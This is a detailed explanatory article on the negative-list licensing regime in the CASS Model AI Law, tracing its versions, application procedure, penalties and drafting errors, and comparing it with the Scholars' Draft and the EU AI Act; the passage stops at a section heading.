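# The negative list and licensing regime in the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' Model AI Law

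## What is the Model AI Law, and what is a negative list?

The Model AI Law (人工智能示范法) is a draft statute on artificial intelligence for China. A group of scholars around Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) first published it in August 2023. CASS is a research institution under the State Council, China's cabinet. The draft has no legal force. China has no general statute on AI, and the group offers the draft as a model for one. It revises the text from time to time and publishes the revisions as numbered versions.

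The draft's central rule is that nobody may develop or provide any AI product or service on a "negative list" without first getting a government license. Products and services not on the list need at most a filing, which means registering information about them with the authority.

The negative-list rule dates from version 1.0, and the drafters have kept it. The abstract of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) describes a "licensing and registry regulatory system predicated upon a negative list". *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, uses nearly the same words and adds that the regime is "risk-calibrated".

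### The drafters and their versions

Version 1.0 appeared on 15 August 2023, the day China's interim rules on generative AI took effect. Stanford University's DigiChina project, which translates and discusses Chinese technology policy, published an English text within days and asked five specialists for comments. In the introduction to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), Graham Webster identifies Zhou Hui as deputy director of the academy's research office for cyber and information law and chair of a project on the ethics and regulation of AI. In their explanatory note, the drafters presented the text as a reference for legislative work and announced that version 2.0 would follow.

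The first revision, version 1.1, made light changes and came out on 7 September 2023. Version 2.0 followed on 16 April 2024 and involved many institutions outside CASS. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that 20 academies and universities and one company were behind it, and that some of the experts advise the government on AI legislation. The additions in version 2.0 included an expert committee on ethics, duties for state bodies and platform operators, and tax benefits for spending on AI safety. Version 3.0, dated 28 June 2025, names 30 drafters. It added protections for whistleblowers, clauses on the rights of end users, and a "safe harbor" that limits liability for generative AI. It appears to be the current text, as no 2026 version had come to light by early December 2026.

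Much of this history comes from *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, which surveys Chinese AI regulation and compares the Model AI Law with a rival draft. Wang, Zhu and their three co-authors are also listed among the drafters of version 3.0, so the paper is an insider account of the draft. One of the five works as a data protection officer at a technology company, Dreamsmart Group, and another works at the National Information Center, a state body.

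### What an expert draft counts for

Only the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, and its Standing Committee can pass a national statute. Ministries under the State Council often prepare the bill. Scholars contribute early, after the government has announced a law but before anyone has settled its contents. Version 1.0 came out at this stage, a few months after the State Council had put an AI law on its agenda. According to Webster, a scholars' proposal sometimes feeds directly into the official work and visibly influences the bill that the NPC opens to public comment, but sometimes the whole effort stalls.

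China's privacy statute, the Personal Information Protection Law, is the standard example of stalling. A government office asked a team that included the CASS scholar Zhou Hanhua to work on such a law. The team delivered a draft in 2005, but the effort then stopped for years. By the time officials resumed it in the late 2010s, technology and the surrounding law had changed so much that the draft no longer fitted. According to DigiChina, little of the draft's content is visible in the statute that took effect in 2021.

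Wang and colleagues cite the same privacy law for the opposite purpose, as evidence that experts have "substantially shaped" Chinese legislation. Both accounts rest on one interview with Zhou Hanhua, and they conflict less than they seem to. Scholars can have considerable influence on how officials think about a subject even if their draft is set aside. The idea of a negative list could therefore outlive the Model AI Law, or a statute could adopt the draft's other ideas without the list. The government had requested the 2005 text, but it still became outdated. Numbered versions partly address this problem, since the group can keep its proposal in step with the technology as long as it keeps revising.

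### Where negative lists come from

The Model AI Law borrows the idea of a negative list from Chinese economic law, where it had already changed how the state treats foreign investors and then businesses in general.

For decades, foreign companies needed official approval to set up a venture in China, whatever the industry. In September 2013 the Shanghai government published a "negative list" of 190 restrictions on foreign investment in the city's new free-trade zone. Outside those restrictions, foreign investors no longer needed case-by-case approval. Three years later the NPC Standing Committee amended the national statutes on the same pattern, so that foreign ventures in listed industries still needed approval but all others only had to file. Zhou Hui's group later proposed almost exactly this structure for AI. The Foreign Investment Law, in force since 2020, made the negative list a permanent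 part of the system and replaced the filing with a duty to report information.

The second list covers market access and applies to Chinese and foreign businesses alike. After trials in four provinces and cities from 2016, the government introduced it nationwide in December 2018. One part of the list contains activities closed to every investor, and the other contains activities that a business may enter only with permission. Any business may enter activities that are on neither part, on equal terms. The list has shrunk from 151 items in 2018 to 106 in the 2025 edition.

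A negative list lets a business do anything the list does not name. Where the law works by general approval, or by a list of permitted activities, a business that finds nothing about its plans has to assume that it may not proceed. With a negative list, the state has to name what it wants to control, and anything nobody thought of is allowed until someone revises the list. This is a modest concession in industries such as mining or tobacco, where officials know roughly what exists, but a larger one in AI, where unforeseen products are normal.

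Under the draft, the items on the negative list are open to anyone who gets a license. The name can suggest a list of forbidden things, and the writer Johanna Costigan described the items as "off-limits" in the DigiChina forum. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, pointed out in the same forum that version 1.0 has no list of prohibited applications, unlike the market-access list, which closes some sectors. An AI service that isn't on the negative list would still have to meet the draft's general duties and existing rules on data, privacy and content, just as a factory outside the market-access list must still obey environmental law.

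### A license and a filing

China's Administrative Licensing Law, in force since 2004, defines a license as the act by which an authority, after examining an application, allows someone to engage in a specific activity. The applicant must wait for the authority's decision, and the authority can refuse. Going ahead without a license is an offense even if it causes no harm. A filing (备案) in its pure form involves no decision by the authority. The business submits information and carries on, and the authority uses that information to supervise it later.

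The same statute restricts who may create a licensing requirement. The NPC and its Standing Committee can do so by law and the State Council by regulation, and local legislatures have a narrower power. A ministry or agency cannot do so through its own rules. China's AI rules so far come mostly from one agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and rank as departmental rules, two steps below a statute. The agency can demand filings and security assessments, but a general licensing regime for AI, like the one the Model AI Law proposes, would need the national legislature or the State Council.

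The existing filings rest on three sets of rules: on recommendation algorithms (2022), on "deep synthesis" such as face-swapping and voice cloning (2023), and on generative AI (2023). Not every system has to be filed. According to 解, 任 and 周 (2026), three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, the test is whether a service has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilize society. Providers of recommendation services that meet it must file their algorithms and carry out a security assessment, and for deep synthesis the companies that supply the technology must file too. Generative AI falls under the 2023 rules when a provider offers it to the public in China, and research that the public cannot access is exempt. By August 2024 the registers held 2,579 entries, according to a tally that Wang and colleagues cite: 1,919 deep-synthesis algorithms, 446 algorithms for information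 services, 188 generative AI services and 26 local registrations. The total must be higher now. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, records for July 2026 that seven generative AI services running on mobile phones had completed filing. It also reports that the cyberspace authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first results of an enforcement campaign. The campaign's targets included missing filings, missing labels on AI-generated content and weak control of training data.

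In practice, these filings work much like license applications. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, states that providers of generative AI services subject to the regime must complete the filing, and where applicable the security assessment, before launch. Under the Model AI Law, a product that is not on the negative list could launch first and file afterwards. The proposal might therefore reduce the current burden for many chatbots, provided that they stayed off the list and the older rules no longer applied.

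It is uncertain whether the negative list would replace the older rules. Dorwart expected the filing requirements to overlap and cause problems for companies with compliance programs in several countries. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which led the English translation, considered the existing registry and security reviews strong tools already and thought a negative list could add to them. Both were writing about version 1.0 in August 2023. More rules have been introduced since then, which has increased the risk of overlapping filings.

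### Legislation at the end of 2026

Legal 500 reports that no official draft of an AI law has been released, although AI legislation featured in the NPC's work plans for both 2025 and 2026. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) sorts its projects into three groups: 15 bills already under review, 19 due for a first reading, and a longer set of "preparatory" projects. The last group includes legislation on the "healthy development" of AI, alongside projects on taxation and online abuse. Under the plan, the relevant bodies are to carry out research and drafting for these projects, and review will be scheduled as circumstances allow.

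Two years earlier, the Standing Committee's plan for 2024 had also listed the healthy development of AI as a preparatory project, as Wang and colleagues report. The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 were more definite, naming a draft AI law among the bills it would submit to the Standing Committee. Its 2026 agenda refers more loosely to accelerating comprehensive AI legislation and lists separate work on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

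Officials have repeatedly promised to speed up work on an AI law. IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reports one such promise, made on 31 July by Jiang Yi, spokesperson of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the same agency, said on 3 November that the government would move faster on a basic and comprehensive AI law. The article gives no date for a bill and notes that China still has no unified national statute on AI. The Standing Committee closed its session three days later. It passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, and ratified the agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. All three laws had been in the two upper groups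 of the 2026 plan. A preparatory project can move up, but there is no public sign of the AI law doing so.

The slow pace may be deliberate. In Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng, another legal scholar at CASS, says that China starts with small, quick rules, then adds special regulations for particular problems, and gradually builds a complete system. On that view, a general statute comes late and builds on the filing rules.

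Two later drafts compete with the Model AI Law. In March 2024 a group including Zhang Linghan published the Scholars' Draft, which drops the negative list and reserves its heavier duties for "critical AI". In the autumn of 2026 four institutes at or linked to Zhejiang University published another. It has 99 articles in eight chapters, cut from 174 articles over five rounds of revision, according to 红星新闻's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布 对话孙笑侠* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar Sun Xiaoxia. Scholars who spoke to the business magazine Caixin for *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said that it responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, the load on small firms, and too many procedures to complete in advance. A license is one such advance procedure, so the Model AI Law would have to keep its licensing regime from adding to that last complaint.

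## How would a product get onto the list, and what would a license require?

DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) contains the full text of version 1.0 in English translation and the original Chinese. The article numbers below refer to that version. Version 2.0 requires filing for fewer of the products outside the list. Zhou Hui describes it in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a collection of short papers by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and other legal scholars. Version 3.0 came out on 29 March 2025 at a forum on AI and the rule of law, according to Legal Daily's *智能向善的新解法* (2025). The English text is dated 28 June.

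### Who writes the list, and by what test

Under Article 23, the national AI authority takes the lead in drawing up the list and updates it periodically. Version 1.0 gives this job to a National AI Office, which would also grant and withdraw licenses, investigate violations and impose fines. Zhou Hui defends a single authority as a solution to "nine dragons managing the water", a Chinese idiom for several agencies regulating the same thing. Wang and colleagues call the framework "centralized" and "precautionary".

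Article 12 requires other departments, including the relevant military ones, to cooperate with the office, so they would presumably contribute to the list. But no article provides for public consultation, an expert opinion or a hearing for companies whose products are about to be listed, and none sets a fixed interval for updates.

The authority has to consider how important the AI is to economic and social development. It also has to consider how much harm would follow if someone attacked, tampered with or destroyed the AI, or illegally obtained or used it. This covers harm to national security, the public interest, the lawful rights of individuals and organizations, or economic order. Version 1.0 does not weight the two criteria or give an example of a listed product.

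This formula closely follows the one that Article 21 of China's Data Security Law uses to sort data by importance. The rival Scholars' Draft sorts AI by much the same criteria, as Zhang Linghan explains in the 2024 collection. A system that balances the load on a provincial power grid clearly meets the test, because the economy depends on it and an attacker who took it over could black out a region. The formula fits some other dangers less well. Data does little harm until somebody steals, alters or misuses it, but an AI system can do harm without an intruder. A hospital's triage software, for example, can give bad advice when nobody has attacked it or used it illegally. The harm criterion does not obviously cover such software, though the authority could still list it for its social importance.

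China's market-access list has a different legal basis. The National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Commerce and the State Administration for Market Regulation issue it jointly, with the approval of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council. According to the introduction to the current edition, *市场准入负面清单（2025 年版）* (2025), every restriction on the list needs a basis in a law, an administrative regulation, a State Council decision or a local regulation. Provincial governments may add temporary measures. The market-access list therefore collects restrictions that exist elsewhere, whereas adding a product to the AI list would itself make it illegal to develop that product without a license. The legislature would approve licensing in general, and the AI authority would decide which products needed a license.

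Article 73 requires the authority to publish the list at least six months before the law takes effect. The authority must also publish later revisions promptly, but version 1.0 sets no minimum notice for them and has no transition rule for products already on sale. Read literally, Article 24 would require the provider of a newly listed product to withdraw it until the authority approved it. In version 3.0, Zhou and colleagues add a "policy adaptability assessment", which evaluates whether new and existing legal instruments still suit the technology. The assessment might lead to revisions of the list, but it would not by itself give companies more notice of them.

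### What needs a license

The license requirement covers development, which Article 71 defines to include designing algorithms, labeling training data, and training, optimizing and testing models. A company would therefore need a license before labeling any training data for a listed product, even for research that the current rules on generative AI exempt. People and organizations that only use a listed product would not need a license.

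A developer would have to work out whether a product belonged on the list before building it. This is manageable for a tool with a fixed purpose, such as software that reads X-rays, but harder for a general model, whose uses may emerge only after training. Under Article 32, anyone with doubts about developing or providing listed AI may ask the authority for an explanation, and the authority must respond promptly. A company could perhaps use this right to ask whether its own project needed a license, though the article sets no deadline for the answer and does not make it binding.

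Article 43 requires developers of foundation models to manage security risks, set rules for companies that build on the model, and publish a yearly report on social responsibility. They must also set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development. These duties apply even if the model is not on the negative list and therefore needs no license.

### Conditions and paperwork

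Article 25 sets eight conditions for a license. The applicant must be a legal person established in China, and its main person in charge must be a Chinese citizen. It must have dedicated staff who know about quality control, safety, human oversight and compliance, and sound systems for managing quality and data security and for reviewing research ethics. It must also have "safe and controllable" technical safeguards, an emergency plan, and suitable premises, facilities and funding. The eighth condition is to meet any other requirements in laws or administrative regulations, but not those found only in ministry rules, which rank lower.

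The Chinese text requires staff "suited to the risk", a phrase missing from the English version. A small firm with one of the less dangerous products on the list might therefore need only a few specialists.

Nearly all the conditions in Article 25 concern the applicant. Only the technical safeguards relate directly to the AI, and the article sets no required error rate, test score or limit on capabilities. The authority would learn more about the product from the application file, which under Article 26 includes an index of technical documents, a summary of logs from the safeguards and a safety assessment report, along with proof that the applicant meets the other conditions. These documents suit a finished product. A company seeking permission to start development would have no logs and little to assess, but version 1.0 has no shorter file for it to submit.

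The conditions also exclude individuals, who can be developers under Article 71 but cannot get a license because only legal persons qualify. Article 41 lets foreign companies meet the draft's general duties through a representative in China, but to license a listed product they would need a Chinese subsidiary with a Chinese citizen in charge. Moving development overseas would not necessarily avoid the requirement, because the law would also apply to work done abroad if it affected China's national security, its public interests or the rights of people and organizations in China.

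Article 59 uses "negative list" in a second sense, which applies specifically to foreigners. If a foreign organization or individual uses AI in ways that violate Chinese citizens' rights or harm national security or the public interest, the authority may put them on a negative list and then restrict or ban their AI activities in China. This list would contain the names of people and organizations rather than products, and being on it would not give them a way to get a license. The article closely resembles Article 42 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which gives its blacklist a separate name. A statute based on the draft would be clearer if it did the same.

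### From application to decision

Suppose the law were in force and the authority accepted an application on Tuesday, 2 March 2027. Under Article 27, it would have 10 working days, until 16 March, for a preliminary review of the papers. If anything was missing, it could ask the applicant to supply it, and an applicant who failed to without good reason would count as having withdrawn. If the papers were complete, the authority would have to decide within 45 days of accepting the application, by 16 April. With approval from the person in charge, it could take 10 more days, until 26 April, but would have to tell the applicant why. It would also have to give any refusal in writing, with reasons.

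The longest wait is thus 55 days. The 45 days include the preliminary review, because the Chinese text uses the same word, 受理 (acceptance), for the start of both periods. They are apparently calendar days, since the same article specifies working days for the review. The English translation could be read as allowing a longer wait, because it starts the preliminary review when the authority "receives" the application and the 45 days when it "accepts" it. If the two periods ran one after the other, the final date would be 10 May.

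China's Administrative Licensing Law normally gives authorities 20 working days to decide and allows an extension of 10, for a total of about six weeks, compared with almost eight under the draft. Neither period looks long for a technical assessment of a dangerous system, but an applicant could wait longer. Version 1.0 does not explain how a request for missing papers affects the deadline, and it sets no consequence for a late decision, so an applicant who heard nothing by 26 April would still have no license. AI that may affect national security must also pass a security review under Article 52. That review follows other national rules, and its outcome is final.

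A product outside the list could go on sale without prior approval. Under Article 44, its provider must file with the authority within 10 working days of launch. The filing contains the provider's name and contact details, information about the product and its algorithms, a safety self-assessment, and the text proposed for public disclosure. If the filing is complete, the authority must register it, issue a number and announce it within 30 working days. Article 45 gives the authority no power to reject a complete filing because it objects to the product. If anything is missing, the authority has 10 working days to ask for it.

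| Date in 2027 | Product on the list | Product off the list |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Authority accepts the application | Product goes on sale |
| 16 March | Preliminary review ends | Last day to file |
| 16 April | Decision due | Product remains on sale |
| 26 April | Decision due if extended | Product remains on sale |
| End of April | A successful applicant may operate | Filing number due, if the provider filed on the last day |

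Version 2.0 also exempts providers below a certain number of users from filing. Developers who do not supply AI to others had no filing duty under Article 44 of version 1.0, and Zhou Hui states that exemption explicitly.

The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms already let providers file after launch. Providers have 10 working days from launch to file, and the authority has 30 working days to register a complete file. In practice, however, existing filings resemble license applications. An authority can turn a filing into a license without changing the rule's wording, for instance by treating files as incomplete until it is satisfied with the product. The issuers of the market-access list forbid officials to set up a license and call it a filing. Version 1.0 has no equivalent ban, although its deadlines would make delay easier to challenge.

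### Duties under a license

Many of a licensed company's duties also apply to companies that only file. All developers and providers must test their AI for security before launch, fix defects, prevent harmful bias and manage risks. Providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also explain decisions that greatly affect individuals' rights if users ask, and audit their products at least every two years.

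Article 42 also requires developers of listed products to keep technical documents, run a quality management system and carry out safety assessments during development. Article 50 gives providers similar duties for the product's whole life, and requires them to ensure that people can intervene or take over at any time while the AI is operating automatically. This takeover duty falls only on providers, so a developer who designed a system without a way to interrupt it would breach the duty only indirectly, by failing to help the provider meet it.

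The documents and the quality system must meet "the requirements of this law", but version 1.0 never specifies those requirements. The AI authority would probably have to supply them, since Article 51 empowers it to write rules and organize standards. Until then, the clearest extra burdens on a listed product would be the license itself and the need for human takeover.

Each license must state its duration and scope. Version 1.0 sets no standard term, but it lets holders apply for renewal six months before expiry. Holders must display the license number prominently on the product.

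Article 29 requires a license holder to apply again if it goes beyond the scope of its license, or if technical improvements, new uses or a different group of users change the risk. For example, a diagnostic assistant licensed for doctors would probably need a new license before patients could use it at home. The wording covers any change in risk, so even an update that made a product safer could require a new application. For software that changes every few weeks, reapplying may matter more than the first application. Each new license could take up to 55 days, and no article specifies whether the company may keep running the old version in the meantime.

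A provider that wants to close its service must publish its plan and notify the authority 30 working days ahead. After closing, it has 30 working days to delete users' personal information. It must return its license and apply for cancellation within three months.

### Losing the license, and fines

The authority can't normally revoke a license at the first offense. Under Article 28, it may suspend a license if the holder's breach of the law is followed by a major security incident, repeated incidents or repeated administrative penalties. It then sets a deadline for corrections, and may revoke the license if the holder misses the deadline or if another incident or penalty occurs after the suspension. For serious breaches of other duties, Article 61 also lets the authority ask the responsible agencies to revoke related permits or the company's business license.

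Under Article 63, a company that works without a license or beyond its scope would be ordered to stop and fined up to 4% of its previous year's revenue. A new laboratory with no revenue would face no fine, because the article sets no fixed sum as an alternative. For serious breaches of ordinary duties, Article 61 sets fines of up to 50 million yuan or 4% of revenue, plus fines of up to 1 million yuan for the managers responsible. A licensed start-up with no revenue could therefore be fined more for poor bias controls than an unlicensed one would be for having no license.

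Article 63 also cites the wrong article. It penalizes violations of Article 32, which is about requests for explanations, although the ban on unlicensed work is in Article 24. The Chinese original has the same error, so the translators did not introduce it. The Chinese text refers to Article 32 of "these provisions" (本规定), a phrase more typical of an agency's rules than of a statute.

Other cross-references are wrong too. Article 64 has a second paragraph in the Chinese text, missing from the English, on providers that close a service without canceling their filing. It cites Article 42, but the duty to cancel is in Article 49. Article 61 covers breaches of Articles 34 to 51, but the duties of developers and providers run from Article 33 to Article 50. It therefore omits the general duty of safety in Article 33 and includes Article 51, which describes the authority's job. These mistakes are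 easy to correct in a model text, but if the one in Article 63 were enacted, a company caught without a license would have an argument against paying its fine.

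## How is the scheme meant to protect both innovation and safety?

Zhou Hui's 2024 essay on version 2.0 explains why the drafters chose a negative list. AI changes fast and has a lot of room to grow, and the drafting group worried that a law with several risk classes and unclear criteria would disrupt companies' plans and raise their compliance costs. A company that can't tell which class its product falls into has to prepare for the strictest one or hold the product back. The group therefore used only two categories, so activities on the negative list are controlled in advance and all others are supervised afterwards.

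Zhou describes development and safety as supporting each other, but the draft pursues them through different parts of the scheme. Companies outside the list avoid the cost of reviews and licenses, while the list guards against what Zhou calls "key risks" (关键风险). Zhou considers the existing rules too weak to guard against those risks because they rank low in the legal hierarchy, cover a limited range of activities and give regulators few tools.

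Another drafter, Wang Jun, made a more commercial argument when version 1.0 came out. As Johanna Costigan reported in the DigiChina forum, Wang thought that consumers' distrust was limiting the AI industry's growth, and that "clear and specified obligations can significantly improve the business environment". Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese institute for AI strategy, similarly said in Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) that version 2.0 marks the legal boundaries of AI business more exactly, so companies can follow them more easily. Neither offers figures on what companies lose to unclear rules. The argument is plausible, but it supports any clear law, including a very strict one, so it can't settle how strict the law should be.

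### Three groups instead of two

Version 2.0 requires a license for some products, a filing for others, and neither for a third group. According to Zhou's essay, the third group consists of unlisted services that have not reached "a certain scale of users" and unlisted work that is purely research and development.

Zhou gives no number for the threshold. For comparison, a binding Chinese rule in force since July 2026 requires providers of AI companions and similar "humanlike" services to submit a security assessment once they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to the law firm Han Kun (2026). Providers must also submit one at launch and after major changes, so small services have to file too. The published summary of version 3.0 by Zhou and colleagues mentions a registry but no user threshold, so the three-way sort is certain only for version 2.0.

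A university laboratory might train a language model to study how children learn grammar. If the model is not on the negative list and nobody outside the laboratory uses it, the laboratory needs no license and files nothing, but under version 1.0 it still has a developer's general duties, including ethics reviews. Han Xuzhi, a legal scholar in Shanghai who contributed to the same 2024 collection as Zhou, objects to this kind of coverage. Han argues that covering pure research would burden many university laboratories with duties such as risk assessment, and that the law should cover development only when the product will go to third parties or the public.

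The laboratory's position is less clear if it publishes the model for anyone to download. Under China's existing rules, releasing a model on a platform such as GitHub or Hugging Face requires no filing, according to Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025), a report on a paper in *Science* by Zhu Yue and others. Under version 2.0, the laboratory's position would depend on whether publication counts as providing AI and, if so, on how many users the model has. Users are hard to count once people run copies on their own machines.

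A start-up whose chatbot answers tenants' questions for 5,000 users gains more from the change. Under version 1.0 it would have to file soon after launch, but under version 2.0 it would not have to file until it passed the threshold, assuming the authority set the threshold above 5,000 users. It would still have a provider's general duties, such as testing.

In the 2024 collection, Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, supplies a reason for such relief, reporting that small Chinese AI firms generally know little about the current rules and warning that identical duties for everyone could give large companies an advantage. Version 2.0 only partly meets this concern, because its exemption depends on how many users a service has, not on the size of the company. A three-person firm with a popular free app would have to file,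 even though a technology giant's new app would be exempt in its first weeks.

In the third case, suppose the authority has listed software that balances the load on a provincial power grid. Its developer and provider need licenses even if it has only one customer, because the user threshold does not affect listed products. This is sensible, since the harm from a blackout depends little on how many customers the software has. The rule also gives small firms no exemption for small trials.

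### Help for companies, by version

Several other provisions, two of them dating from version 1.0, are supposed to make up for the burden of the scheme. Article 56 sets up a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out products under the authority's supervision and on easier terms. The authority must publish the conditions for taking part, how the tests work, and the participants' duties and reductions in liability. The article does not specify whether a listed product could enter the sandbox without a license. If it could, the sandbox would be the draft's most valuable concession to start-ups, because they could show the authority a working product before paying for a full application. Cheng wants easier entry and cheaper testing for small firms, but Article 56 guarantees neither.

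The second is leniency. Under Article 55, the authority lists minor violations that it will deal with through criticism, interviews and meetings instead of penalties. Article 54 lets a company keep operating after a serious risk is found if it promises to fix the problem by a deadline and can effectively prevent harm, though the authority may still order it to stop.

Article 69 goes much further. If a company breaks the law but an evaluation finds its compliance program effective, the authority should treat the breach as minor and exempt the company from punishment. If the breach is a crime, prosecutors may decide not to arrest or charge, or may recommend a lighter sentence. This gives companies a reason to build compliance programs before anything goes wrong. But the article makes no exception for serious harm or for unlicensed work on listed products, so a company with an effective compliance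 program could train a listed model without a license and then argue that it should not be fined. The words "in accordance with the law" leave the authority some room to refuse, but the drafters could have protected the license requirement by excluding unlicensed work from Article 69.

Version 1.0 encourages open-source platforms and communities but gives their contributors no special treatment. Qiheng Chen criticized this in the DigiChina forum, arguing that researchers who publish models may lack the resources for continuing compliance work and that open models put competitive pressure on dominant firms. Under certain conditions, version 2.0 reduces or removes liability for people who supply AI free of charge and as open source. Zhou adds that the law could provide special compliance guides for open-source projects and encourage the government to buy open-source products that meet national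 standards.

Zhou describes relief from liability rather than an exemption from licensing, so a listed model would presumably still need a license even if its developer gave it away. There is a good safety reason to require one. Han argues for exempting free open-source AI because its suppliers can hardly control what others do with it, but that lack of control also makes the release of a dangerous model harder to correct than the launch of a dangerous online service, which its provider can switch off. A developer who has published a listed model would also struggle to meet version 1.0's duty to ensure that people can intervene while it is running.

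Version 2.0 also introduced tax credits for developers and providers that spend on AI safety. This provision serves both aims most directly, because it lowers the cost of the precautions the law requires. Zhou's essay does not give a rate or define which spending would qualify. An ordinary tax credit does little for an unprofitable start-up that owes no tax, unless the state pays the credit in cash or lets the company use it in later years.

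Other proposals in the essay favor innovation at some cost to other interests. Zhou suggests reducing the duty to protect personal information during the development of foundation models, and creating special AI zones where cities would have more freedom to set their own rules. Version 3.0 extends the support to small and medium-sized companies through tax incentives and third-party evaluation. Its safe harbor for generative AI is meant for cases where the cause of the harm is uncertain or many people share responsibility.

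Most of this help concerns money and liability. None of it, except perhaps the sandbox, would clearly get a listed product to market sooner.

### Two other places to draw the line

The Scholars' Draft reserves its heavier duties for "critical AI". Zhang Linghan, who led the drafting, names three kinds in the 2024 collection: AI used in critical information infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain capability level. The authority would issue classification guidelines and update them as the technology changed. Developers and providers of critical AI would have to assess and disclose risks, prepare for emergencies and meet organizational requirements. Zhang would exempt scientific research and free open-source AI.

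Under the rival draft, according to Wang and colleagues, companies could build and launch AI systems without prior approval, and special duties would begin only once the authority had designated a system as critical. The rival draft is also easier on ordinary products, because a person harmed by ordinary AI would have to prove fault, while a developer of critical AI would have to disprove it. Article 66 of the Model AI Law's version 1.0 places the burden of proof on any developer or provider that has neglected its duties, whether or not the product is on the negative list.

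The freedom to build first has limits, however. Yang Jianjun, a co-author of the rival Scholars' Draft (*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*) with Zhang and others, argues in the 2024 collection that developers should plan, build and use safety measures at the same time as the critical AI. To do this, a developer must guess during design whether the authority will later call the system critical. The Scholars' Draft removes the wait for a license but leaves some of the uncertainty that Zhou's group wanted to avoid.

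The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI mainly by use. It bans some practices outright, including certain kinds of manipulation (Smuha, 2025, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*). The next tier down is "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or serves as a safety component of certain regulated products. The act lists the high-risk uses, and the European Commission can amend part of the list within limits. A provider whose system falls under a listed use may still conclude that it poses no significant risk, but must document its reasons.

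In the EU, a high-risk system must pass a "conformity assessment" before it goes on the market or into service. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this assessment itself. In other cases, an independent "notified body" does it. Article 34, reproduced by Delilegal, requires these bodies to avoid unnecessary burdens and take account of the provider's size. Jason Zhou saw some resemblance between version 1.0 of the Model AI Law and the EU's approach, since both set duties by risk. But an EU company can normally train a high-risk system without permission, and can often sell it based on its own assessment.

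| | Model AI Law | Scholars' Draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who draws the line | The AI authority, in a published list | The statute names the types, and the authority issues guidelines | The legislature, with limited changes by the Commission |
| When control applies | Before development or supply | After designation as critical AI | Before market release or use |
| Main cost in the strict group | License, waiting time and continuing duties | Risk assessment, disclosure and emergency planning | Conformity assessment, documents and continuing duties |
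| Pure research | Needs a license if listed | Exempt | Exempt |

The Model AI Law is the strictest of the three about timing and the only one that would clearly let the state stop a project before training began. Whether that is an advantage depends on the product. If a hiring tool turns out to be biased, its provider can withdraw it and the employer can reconsider the applicants, so a check before sale may be enough. The case for early control is stronger for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, since thieves could copy it before its developer offered it to anyone.

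### A "precautionary" draft with a pro-innovation case

Wang and colleagues call the Model AI Law centralized and precautionary, and describe the Scholars' Draft as more flexible. They wrote in late 2024, so their judgment concerns the Model AI Law up to version 2.0. All five of their names appear on the list of drafters for version 3.0. The list gives no affiliations, but so many matches are very unlikely to be chance. Their judgment therefore deserves more weight, because drafters have little to gain from calling their own text less flexible than a competitor's.

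The same paper also supports much of Zhou's account. It describes the negative list as a way to concentrate supervision where it is most needed and let less sensitive AI develop "with minimal administrative burden", and it finds a shift toward incentives between versions 1.0 and 2.0. The two descriptions are compatible because they apply to different products. Version 2.0 is a light regime for the tenants' chatbot, and a clear improvement on version 1.0, but it is still precautionary for the power-grid software, even with tax credits.

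Protecting innovation is a weaker argument for licensing, because the Scholars' Draft would also leave ordinary products alone without requiring a license for anyone. Licensing products on the negative list therefore has to be justified by safety, and in particular by the need to prevent harm that a company could do before a regulator under the Scholars' Draft had designated its system as critical.

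The drafters' argument on that point is reasonable, but their mechanism is incomplete, since under version 1.0 the authority would judge the product mainly from the safety assessment in the application file. If officials read that assessment closely, a license could keep a dangerous system from being built. If they only check that it is in the file, the process delays the company by up to 55 days with very little benefit to the public. The consequences of such a mistake would grow with the number of listed products. Jason Zhou concluded in the DigiChina forum that the balance between innovation and safety would depend on exactly what regulators put on the list.

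## Is the negative list too vague to work?

Two contributors to the DigiChina forum doubted that version 1.0 made clear what the list would contain. Jason Zhou found the draft "hazy" about which capabilities count as high-risk, and saw no explanation of how the authority would develop the list or how it would relate to the Ministry of Science and Technology's ethics reviews. Mingli Shi worried more about the effect on companies, because an "extensive, broad, or vague" list could hold back the technology that the drafters wanted to leave free. Shi thought the draft lacked the details or criteria to show whether the list would be like that.

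Article 23 does contain criteria, namely the importance of the AI and the harm that would follow if someone attacked or misused it. Shi's worry remains, but vague criteria would cause a different problem from vague entries. If an entry on the list is vague, a company can't tell whether its product is legal today. If only the criteria are vague, the company can tell that, but it can't predict what the authority will list next year.

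### Criteria borrowed from data law

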